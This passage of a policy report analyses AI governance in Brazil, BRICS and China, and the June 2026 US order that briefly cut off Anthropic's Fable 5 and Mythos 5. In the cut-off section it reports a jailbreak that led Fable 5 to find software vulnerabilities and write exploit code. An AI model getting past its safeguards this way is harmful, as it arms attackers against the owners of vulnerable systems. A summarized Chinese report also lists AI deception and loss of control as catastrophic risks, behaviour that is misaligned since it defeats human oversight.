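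Below these come high-risk uses, which would be legal but subject to extra duties. They include:

- traffic control, water supply and electricity networks;
- admission to schools and universities, and the monitoring of students;
- hiring, promoting and evaluating workers;
- setting priorities for emergency services, and assisting medical diagnosis;
- criminal investigation;
- self-driving vehicles in public places.

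Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, could require companies to assess some high-risk systems for discrimination, security problems and breaches of privacy before using them, according to Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026). Companies could also have to show what data and criteria lay behind a decision. Developers and suppliers would be responsible, as well as the companies that use a system. People would have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and a public authority would oversee compliance, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*.

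The Senate also wrote rules for general-purpose and generative models. Developers would have to make a preliminary risk assessment, and if a model posed a "systemic risk", they would have to document their tests and the dangers they could not remove before putting it on the market. These are mainly duties to test and record. They are weaker than the voluntary promise companies made in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within limits, but they would be legally binding. Almost all leading models come from the United States and China, so the law's effect would depend on foreign companies, and Brazil would have to rely on the size of its market to make them comply.

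Brazil's bill would therefore protect people mainly from present harms. Most of the banned and high-risk uses concern decisions about a person's job, education, health or freedom, the areas where African researchers and the G77 also see the greatest danger. Unlike the G77, which discusses these harms in terms of principles, Brazil's senators tried to give individuals enforceable protections.

### Why the bill stalled

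The senators had already made one large concession to get the bill through. An earlier version's high-risk category included the systems that digital platforms use to produce, recommend and distribute content. The parties agreed to remove them from the category, and the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, said the deal allowed the vote to go ahead. The change relaxed the rules for some of the world's most powerful companies but kept them for employers that screen job applicants with AI.

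The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, set up a special committee with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. On 28 May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, rejected suggestions to delay the vote until 2027. He expected the committee's report on 9 June and perhaps a Chamber vote by the end of that month. On 9 June Motta put off the vote, saying the text was still being written and had to be discussed with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).

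Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso* attributes the delay to disagreement among deputies over parts of the Senate's text. It also quotes Alisson Possa, a professor of digital law, whose argument resembles the gatekeeping charge. Possa wants Congress to prioritize regulation but pair it with incentives for Brazilian technology. Otherwise, he warns, global companies could use the restrictions as barriers against Brazilian firms. A large company can pay for impact assessments more easily than a startup. He also thinks a strong domestic industry would give Brazil more bargaining power abroad.

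India's committee cited a similar worry as a reason to avoid new rules, while Possa cites it as a reason to pair rules with industrial policy. Both put development first, but they disagree about how much compliance costs harm a young industry.

Brazilian deputies kept advancing other AI bills while the main bill waited. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on consumers' rights that covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In August the committee approved another bill, which would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026). Neither vote changed the law, because committee approval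 is only one stage. Brazil's electoral court, however, imposed immediate requirements on companies for the 2026 campaign, and Startupi called these rules severe.

### Lula and the concentration of power

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva objects above all to who controls AI. In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2024, he described an "oligopoly of knowledge" held by a few people and companies based in even fewer countries. At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, he said AI must not become "a privilege for the few" or a means of manipulation in the hands of millionaires, according to D'Auria's article *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* on the Brazilian presidency's summit website.

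His complaint combines two problems that call for different remedies. Wider access would address AI as a privilege, but it could make manipulation worse, and the remedy for that is to regulate the people who own AI. The bill that passed the Senate is weaker on manipulation than the president's speeches, because senators dropped from its high-risk list the platform systems that decide what millions of people read and watch.

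### The BRICS statement from Rio

As chair of BRICS in 2025, Brazil hosted the leaders who agreed on the group's first joint statement on AI governance, which they limited to non-military uses. Brazil's public news agency reported that the statement would guide the group's common stance, especially in talks with the rich countries that lead AI development (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*).

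The leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, with regional bodies and forums that include companies in a complementary role. They called on governments to avoid duplicate and fragmented initiatives "at all costs", because these could deepen inequality between countries and widen the "legitimacy gap" in digital governance. They promised to help put the UN's Dialogue and Scientific Panel into operation, seven weeks before the General Assembly agreed the terms for both.

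At the same time, the leaders affirmed every country's right to establish its own regulatory framework. This is hard to reconcile with their wish, stated in the next paragraph of their text, to avoid "regulatory fragmentation", because more than a hundred countries writing their own rules will produce fragmented rules unless something coordinates them. They proposed technical standards that let systems work together, on the condition that nobody use those standards to keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market.

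They asserted that all countries have a right to benefit from, develop and use AI. They wanted cooperation to ease access to AI and its "critical components", which in practice include advanced chips, and to remove financial barriers to research. They did not mention export controls. They also asked for fair and secure access to data for developing countries, within the limits of privacy law, intellectual property and national security, and for copyright protection against unauthorised use by AI, with fair pay for creators. A few months later, India's drafters leaned towards developers on copyright, suggesting that a separate government committee consider an exception to let companies mine copyrighted text and data, with protection for rights holders.

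The leaders encouraged open-source development, partly because outside researchers can then inspect and audit a system. This is a valid safety argument, and open models also let a country keep a system that a foreign supplier might otherwise withdraw. The leaders did not consider the opposing argument, that a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it and that users can remove its safeguards. That argument matters little for most models but would be decisive for one that could help someone build a biological weapon. The only limit the leaders attached was the phrase "in line with national policies".

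### Safety and AGI in the Rio statement

In a short section on safety, the leaders promised to address "both immediate and long-term risks" and to guard against malicious uses such as fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. They wanted ultimate authority to stay with humans. They did not mention biological or chemical weapons or AI systems that evade oversight, and they did not specifically require developers of frontier models to test them before release.

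They did devote a paragraph to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Under the heading "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI", they called for ethical research and responsible, trusted deployment. Like Lula, they were concerned about concentration, warning that AGI in the hands of a few actors could worsen inequality and create new technological dependence.

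Concentration of power is a serious danger even to people who worry mainly about loss of control, because a few companies could gain extraordinary power from a system that works as intended. But the leaders' concern would not lead them to slow AGI down, since someone who fears only that a few will own it can support building it quickly and sharing it widely. Sharing would not help if nobody could control the system, and might make the system harder to shut down.

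The group's membership also limited what Brazil could say about rights. The Brazilian senators' bill refers to human rights and democratic values, but the leaders' statement, which Brazil signed with China, Russia, Iran and others, refers only to "fundamental rights" and "the rights and interests of humanity". The G77 also omits the term "human rights", probably for the same reason.

### BRICS under India's chair

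India chaired BRICS in 2026 and hosted its summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September. The 11 members adopted a 140-point declaration, mostly on subjects other than AI. On AI, the leaders committed to implementing the Rio statement, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). India therefore kept a text negotiated under Brazil's chair as the group's common position.

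The new wording came largely from India's own AI Impact Summit in February. In one sentence, the BRICS leaders linked access to AI resources, trustworthy systems, science, energy efficiency, and economic growth and social good, which are five of the seven pillars that India's Ministry of External Affairs lists for the February summit. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) reported that the ministers who prepared the BRICS summit were already calling for access and cooperation in May.

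The September leaders also wanted to mitigate "potential risks" and to ensure the "safety" of AI resources, terms missing from the February declaration. India hosted both meetings in the same year, so its preferences are unlikely to explain the difference. American objections are a plausible explanation for the earlier omission, because the United States signed in February and is not a member of BRICS. The evidence isn't strong, because "potential risks" is a standard phrase that commits nobody to anything.

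BRICS added some practical cooperation but little new money. The leaders welcomed a network of startup incubators and agreed to consider a BRICS Startup Innovation Fund, which was still only a concept, according to Abrar (2026) in *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda*. They noted a proposal for a shared repository of digital public infrastructure, an idea close to India's own policy. In finance, they stressed annual exercises in defending against cyberattacks, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). Of the measures in the declaration, these exercises most directly address a danger that frontier models are making worse, though the leaders presented them as protection for banks.

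In the text reproduced in *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), they also deplored attempts to undermine international institutions by "deliberately withholding assessed contributions". A UN-centred system for AI would depend on such contributions if governments moved it beyond voluntary funding.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the summit that the Global South must go from being a "rule-taker" to a "rule-shaper", as quoted in allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). India has made at least one concrete proposal. In Rio, Modi had earlier asked for a system to show whether digital content is real and where it came from, according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2025). Four months later, India's guidelines recommended an international committee of experts to develop global standards for authenticating content. India was asking for global rules on deepfakes while avoiding a general AI law at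 home.

### Whether the diplomacy predicts the rules

India and Brazil could sign the same statements because the statements leave domestic regulation to each government. In Rio the leaders claimed the right to choose their own rules, which allows a government to pass a strict law or none. They also asked for chips, data, money and votes, which a country can want whether or not it requires impact assessments for hiring software. A development-first foreign policy therefore indicates that a government will resist rules imposed from outside, but it is much less useful for predicting the rules that government will adopt at home.

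Brazil's experience supports this. The Senate's vote shows that politicians in a large developing country can accept bans and binding duties while their president campaigns abroad for access. There are two reservations. The first is that senators, not Lula, wrote and passed the bill, whereas in India a ministry that also promotes the AI industry appointed the committee, so much of the difference between the two countries may come from who did the drafting. The second is that the Chamber of Deputies has yet to vote on the bill. If deputies remove the binding duties or never vote, Brazil will end up closer to India than its Senate intended, which would strengthen the case that development-first governments regulate lightly.

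The comparison also shows that strict AI rules don't necessarily focus on frontier risk, a distinction that debates about AI regulation often miss. Brazil's bill is much stricter than India's guidelines, but it emphasizes decisions about individuals. India's guidelines rely on voluntary measures, yet they discuss loss of control more openly than the BRICS leaders did in Rio. A stricter law would do little for the frontier-risk agenda if its duties covered only employers and hospitals. Warnings about loss of control also have little effect unless a regulator has the power to act on them.

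## China's offer of AI capacity-building to developing countries

China was among the BRICS countries that called for wider access to AI in Rio, and it was also the member best placed to supply it. Since 2023 the Chinese government has offered developing countries training, technology and membership of a new organisation in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe the offer in much the same language as the G77 uses for its requests. It is harder to establish how much China has delivered. The most useful part so far is probably a set of AI models that anyone can download, which came from Chinese companies rather than from diplomacy.

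### From principles to a treaty

China assembled the offer over three years:

- In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, it issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles.
- In July 2024 it led the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI capacity-building.
- In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a Chinese action plan on AI capacity-building in New York.
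- In December 2024 China and Zambia founded a Group of Friends on the same subject, an informal caucus of UN member states.
- In July 2025 China released a broader Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- In July 2026 governments signed the agreement to establish WAICO.

None of the steps before the last one was binding, because the action plans are China's own texts, the resolution only makes recommendations, and a group of friends has no powers. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the Chinese texts of these years also call for a balance between development and safety and address the risk of losing control of the technology. The G77's 2026 statements do not mention that risk.

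Li argued for a new organisation by warning delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", and the organisation was to offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Earlier the same month, BRICS leaders had urged governments to avoid duplicate initiatives on AI governance "at all costs". President Xi Jinping then took the proposal to the 2025 summit of APEC, the group of Pacific-rim economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' session (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

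### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and work to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among its objectives. According to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, its tasks include sharing experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education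 projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine.

Xinhua and Klerk.ru do not mention a budget, a scale of contributions or voting rules. A poor country would learn much more from those details than from WAICO's aims. If members pay in proportion to their wealth and each has one vote, WAICO would work much like a UN agency. If China pays for most of it, China will probably have most of the influence, whatever the rules are.

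The membership is broad but does not include the richest democracies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists ten African and twelve Asian founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The Asian founders include Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for public-sector management, to the ceremony, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU member signed.

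Eight more governments joined at the end of July. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members, and China became the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree that took effect on 26 November. It is unclear whether the treaty had entered into force by then.

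Thirty-eight members in four months is a respectable start, since joining an organisation usually takes domestic approval and may cost money. But 140 countries backed China's 2024 resolution, which required neither, and most of the G77 has not signed the WAICO agreement. Tanner and colleagues report that some speakers at a 23 July discussion of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a policy dialogue whose participants speak anonymously, said WAICO had few African participants. That is fair only relative to the size of the African Union, because the ten African founders were less than a fifth of its members but a third of WAICO's. Three of the eight countries that signed later are also African.

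### An offer in the G77's words

Ten days before the signing, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, described the offer in the session on AI divides at the UN's Global Dialogue. He asked governments to start from universal benefit and inclusiveness, keep the UN as the main channel and focus on capacity-building, three points a G77 delegate could also have made (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). Jia called China an "advocate, promoter, and pioneer" in capacity-building, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had already presented WAICO as a concrete response to the Global South's call to bridge the divide.

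Jia uses "digital sovereignty" in a narrow sense, to mean the right to choose AI products without taking sides. The African Union's strategy uses the word for something more demanding, "sovereign AI capabilities" that rest mainly on African investment. A ministry that can choose freely between an American and a Chinese cloud provider has sovereignty in Jia's sense, but its country may still be one of the "mere consumers" of AI that the G77 complained about in May.

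In his speech to the Shanghai conference the day after the signing, Xi compared AI development to a symphony of cooperation rather than one country's solo, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. These remarks were plainly aimed at US export controls, and were sharper than the G77's warning in May about restrictions on technology flows.

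China's offer matches the G77's requests less closely on finance. The G77 wants predictable funding and has pressed for a Global Fund on AI. Chinese officials have mostly offered training, models and joint projects, which China can supply through its own universities and companies in amounts it chooses. This support does not give recipient countries a budget to spend on their own priorities.

### Training, computing power and open models

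Xi's most specific promise in Shanghai was 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries. Shared among a hundred countries, that would be 50 people each, which would help a small state's new regulator but hardly change the skills of a country the size of Nigeria. There is no public count yet of how many people have taken up a place. In July, the G77 had asked for more than one-off training. CGTN's *World AI Conference* reported from the Shanghai event that Fudan University has a new programme for visiting scholars from the Global South. This comes closer to the G77's request because it brings people into a research institution.

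Otherwise the conference mostly produced documents. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). China's economic planning ministry released both a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas of cooperation, including computing, open ecosystems and "security governance". The collection resembles the one governments noted in the New Delhi Declaration and has the same weakness, since a country can copy an example only if it already has the data, staff and machines.

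Computing power is probably the hardest part of the offer for China to give away. Since 2022 the United States has limited China's ability to buy or make advanced AI chips, so Chinese companies need most of what they can get. Huawei showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many chips to raise their combined power, at the Shanghai conference. The system is for sale, and Huawei's planned data centres in Africa are an investment.

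China has delivered capacity-building more through open-weight models than through its diplomatic commitments, according to participants in the July discussion. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it, for example to a language the developer ignored. A hospital could use such a model without sending patients' records abroad, and the developer could not switch it off later. This addresses Arthur Mensch's warning in New Delhi about who holds the on-off switch, and partly meets the G77's request for access to foundation models.

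The models come without the chips to run them or the engineers to adapt them, so they help Brazil and Indonesia more than Sudan. Future releases also depend on company decisions, which can change. The July participants saw Chinese developers moving, under commercial pressure, towards a more mixed approach with staged releases. A country can keep any model it has downloaded, but it has no right to later ones. The Chinese government could also order companies to withhold their strongest models from foreign users, as the United States did in June when it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Xinhua, RCC and Klerk.ru report no promise against this among WAICO's aims. If Beijing restricted access, developing countries could make the same complaint about China that Li Qiang made about monopoly.

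### Chinese reports on frontier risk

The most detailed Chinese-led work on severe risk comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead its AI safety programme, which published a long report in November 2025 and another a year later. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote both. The experts who contributed or commented include staff from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, and for the second report also from Baidu and Huawei.

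Some contributors to the 2026 report came from developing countries: Smart Africa (the alliance that signed the Africa Declaration), the Arab ICT Organization, Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and a Brazilian university. SaferAI, a French group that works on frontier risk, also contributed. The writing group stated that its conclusions do not represent the position of any institution or country, so they are not official Chinese policy. However, a Chinese-led body published the report, and its listed contributors include major Chinese companies.

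*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) sorts AI risks into five areas. It considers crime and misuse, damage to information, and failures of critical systems the most pressing because they have already caused harm. The fourth area is slower social change, such as effects on jobs and education. The fifth is catastrophic and existential risks, which mainly involve loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The paper describes the conditions that could trigger these risks as "insufficiently understood" and recommends "forward-looking assessment".

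The group's advice on how to respond is firmer than that phrase, which on its own could be a polite way to postpone the subject. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the group wants developers to set thresholds in advance and test models for dangerous capabilities before release. It also wants humans to remain able to take over a system, roll it back or shut it down. Ministers in Seoul asked for something similar in 2024, but the G77 and the BRICS leaders have not. The group covers only civilian AI.

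It also assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to August 2026. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker on testing, compliance checks and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The group therefore defines capacity-building partly as access to evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies that more countries can use. This links development to frontier safety, a connection missing from the G77's statements. In Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, had already invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models.

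The 2025 report is more political. It aims for a UN-centred system that provides for both safety and inclusion, and has a chapter on each. It criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades", arguing that such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and that the countries imposing them may lose their technological lead as a result. It adds that zero-sum policies leave other countries less able and less willing to join safety work.

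This is a careful form of the gatekeeping charge, because it concerns the controls' effects more than their makers' intentions. The claim about ability is sound, since a government without compute cannot test frontier models for itself. The claim about willingness is plausible, and China seems to be an example. But the group does not consider in this passage whether some restrictions could be justified, such as those that limit the spread of help with biological weapons.

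The group's 2026 advice is also difficult to reconcile with open-weight models, the most successful part of China's offer. The group's test is whether consequences could be hard to reverse, and nobody can shut down or roll back a model that thousands of people have copied. The group calls for better arrangements for open models, so that people can spot risks early, match the response to the severity and trace responsibility, but none of these would recall a dangerous model after its release. If Beijing took the advice seriously, it would eventually have a safety reason to hold back the models that developing countries value most, and it would have to convince those countries that it was not protecting its own advantage.

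Chinese leaders have been less specific than these researchers. In Shanghai, Xi asked for greater awareness of risks and for AI to stay under human control. The July participants noted that the three risk categories in the International AI Safety Report (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) also appear in Chinese AI law. Some thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only after evidence of human-level AI, while others thought recent American actions and model releases had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

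### Public goods, votes and markets

China's supporters describe the offer as a public good, something people can use without leaving less for others. Open-weight models fit that description well. The Chinese government also proposed WAICO, a treaty body that any country may ask to join, while the United States was rejecting global governance of AI. It did not make members choose between WAICO and other partnerships. Developing countries benefit from these things regardless of China's motives.

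There is also good evidence that China's offer has a commercial purpose. In July 2025 the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center launched a committee of companies. The committee's first product was a guidance framework that a vice-president of the government research academy said would "better guide the global expansion of AI enterprises", according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). Free models can serve the same purpose, because people who build on a Chinese model are likely customers for Chinese cloud services, chips and support.

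The public record gives weaker support to the claim that China is buying votes. WAICO could serve as a caucus, and aligning national strategies could give China some influence over them without a formal vote. The Business Times similarly argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI even without official authority. However, many G77 members did not vote for Russia's draft in November, which China supported. That was one vote on another government's text, so it shows only that China's offer has not yet produced a reliable majority.

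Western observers have tended to dismiss WAICO as a show, and some of the July participants thought it was more about optics than clear commitments. Two Chinese scholars, Cai and Guan (2026), offer a better test in *The Differentiated Global South*, published by Fudan University for the Shanghai conference. They write that inclusive governance depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision", and that it is not difficult to get developing countries onto a list of signatories. In their view, the test is whether those countries can evaluate models, regulate what their governments buy, build data sets and get computing power.

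WAICO has not yet met that standard, and expecting it to do so within months would be unreasonable. Cai and Guan also recommend a multilateral fund for capacity-building and contract clauses that prevent lock-in, where a customer cannot afford to leave a supplier. If China put such clauses into its own contracts, that would be strong evidence that it intends its offer as a public good, since a government that mainly wanted captive markets would have no reason to accept them.

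### The American counter-offer

The United States competes for the same countries by exporting its own AI. In July 2025, days before Li proposed WAICO, President Donald Trump ordered his administration to promote foreign sales of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The finance and technical volunteers that Kratsios offered in New Delhi were meant to help developing countries buy these packages.

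Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain alliance, has become the diplomatic side of this effort. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at its second summit in June 2026, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department has offered modest funding, inviting bids for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The first is a system to certify and speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports.

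Such a project might earn Panama some trade, but it would not train a regulator or give a university computing time. Several of the July participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer its members without a public plan. The American offer is clearly better in quality, because American companies make most of the strongest models. But it has carried more risk for buyers since the June cut-off, and many Pax Silica signatories now want reassurance that they will keep access to US frontier models.

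### How recipients hedge

Many governments accept both offers. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It also sits with Togo, another WAICO member, on the AI for Good Global Commission, a new UN-linked body that includes the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. India belongs to Pax Silica and hosted the 2026 BRICS summit. Brazil signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai a month after taking part in the G7 summit in France as a partner country. The July participants said that companies also turn to Chinese models where American ones are too expensive or unavailable, or combine the two.

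Countries with bargaining power can hedge more easily. Cai and Guan divide the Global South into four types, and put India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among those able to shape their own rules. They place most African Union members in a development-first group, and the Pacific and Caribbean island states in one that relies mainly on regional and multilateral bodies. Cai and Guan doubt that such different countries will form a third pole beside the United States and China. They expect looser cooperation on particular needs, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages.

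Small states may also find it harder to keep both options open as the technology changes. Some of the July participants thought the United States and China could split over standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A ministry with a handful of engineers would then have to pick one system, while a large economy could pay to run two incompatible ones.

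## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company responded by switching both off for everyone. The department dropped the restriction 18 days later, on 30 June, but the cut-off made buyers wary of American AI. Commentators in South Africa and India saw it as technology hoarding, which is the core of the gatekeeping charge. The events are poor evidence of intent to hoard, but they show that one government can withdraw a technology from the rest of the world without explaining why.

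### From the order to the release

The two models grew out of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared since April only with selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These organisations, partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. On 2 June, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including India. According to The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026), the new partners reportedly included the Indian agencies that protect banking, telecoms and power from cyberattack.

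Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Glasswing partners.

The order arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs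 on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide but kept its older models available.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If that is right, the technique gave foreign attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result and ran the comparison itself, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test.

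Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The dispute was over whether the jailbreak had given Fable 5's users that level of ability. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

The government explained its decision in stages. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported the government's claim that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026) added that American officials thought some Mythos partners were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee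 that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. Anthropic says that researchers at the same centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the centre thought the safeguards were good but the remaining risk was still too high. The government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

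Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5. On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, and the company reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags harmless coding requests more often.

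### What stayed restricted

The licence requirement ended for both models. The passage of Lutnick's letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) covers "the Mythos or Fable models" without exceptions. An Indian columnist in Business Standard later wrote that Commerce had freed only Fable 5 and that Mythos 5 remained restricted. Most users did still lack access to Mythos 5, but after 30 June this was because Anthropic chose to offer it only to vetted partners, who accept stricter terms of use.

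Foreign partners waited longer than American ones. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the US organisations the government had approved, and was still "coordinating" with officials on access for other partners at home and abroad. It announced on 1 July that access to both models was restored, but didn't say which foreign partners had Mythos 5 back. Some early Glasswing members seem to have kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

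Officials also kept an informal say over future releases. Anthropic promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as Lutnick put it, and to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without a published order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. A foreign government could therefore face another delay without a new export control to object to.

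### Reactions in South Africa, India and elsewhere

Dewald van Staden, co-founder of the South African start-up Siglia, ran 275 software bots that built digital products for companies. He spent Friday 12 June deploying new ones on Fable 5, and by Sunday morning none of his bots worked. In a TechCentral article by Fanie van Rooyen, he compared the order to vaccine nationalism during the Covid-19 pandemic, when rich countries bought up doses and Africa had to wait. Van Rooyen warned that the United States risked driving the Global South towards China. He wanted South Africa to invest in open-source models that no foreign government can switch off, and to treat AI chips as a strategic national asset.

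The comparison with vaccines is only partly right. Countries that hoarded scarce doses gained what others lost, but access to a model is not used up in the same way, and American customers also lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for two weeks. Van Rooyen overlooked that loss when he wrote that American developers kept unrestricted access. Unlike a vaccine, a model can also be used to attack the country that shared it. The comparison works better for the order in which access returned. When Lutnick first relaxed the ban, American institutions benefited, while foreign hospitals and banks with the same software flaws had to wait.

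Indian officials had more at stake, because they had only just obtained access. In April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the cyber threat from Mythos "as big as a threat of war" (Kumar 2026, *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*). In response, her government asked Washington and Anthropic to let Indian companies use the model for defence. After the order, an executive at one Indian cybersecurity company said firms would have to return to older tools and manual reviews, so fixing a flaw could take weeks instead of hours (Das and Aryan 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). Pankit Desai, who runs another such company, thought the loss of Fable 5 hardly mattered but called the loss of Mythos 5 a setback.

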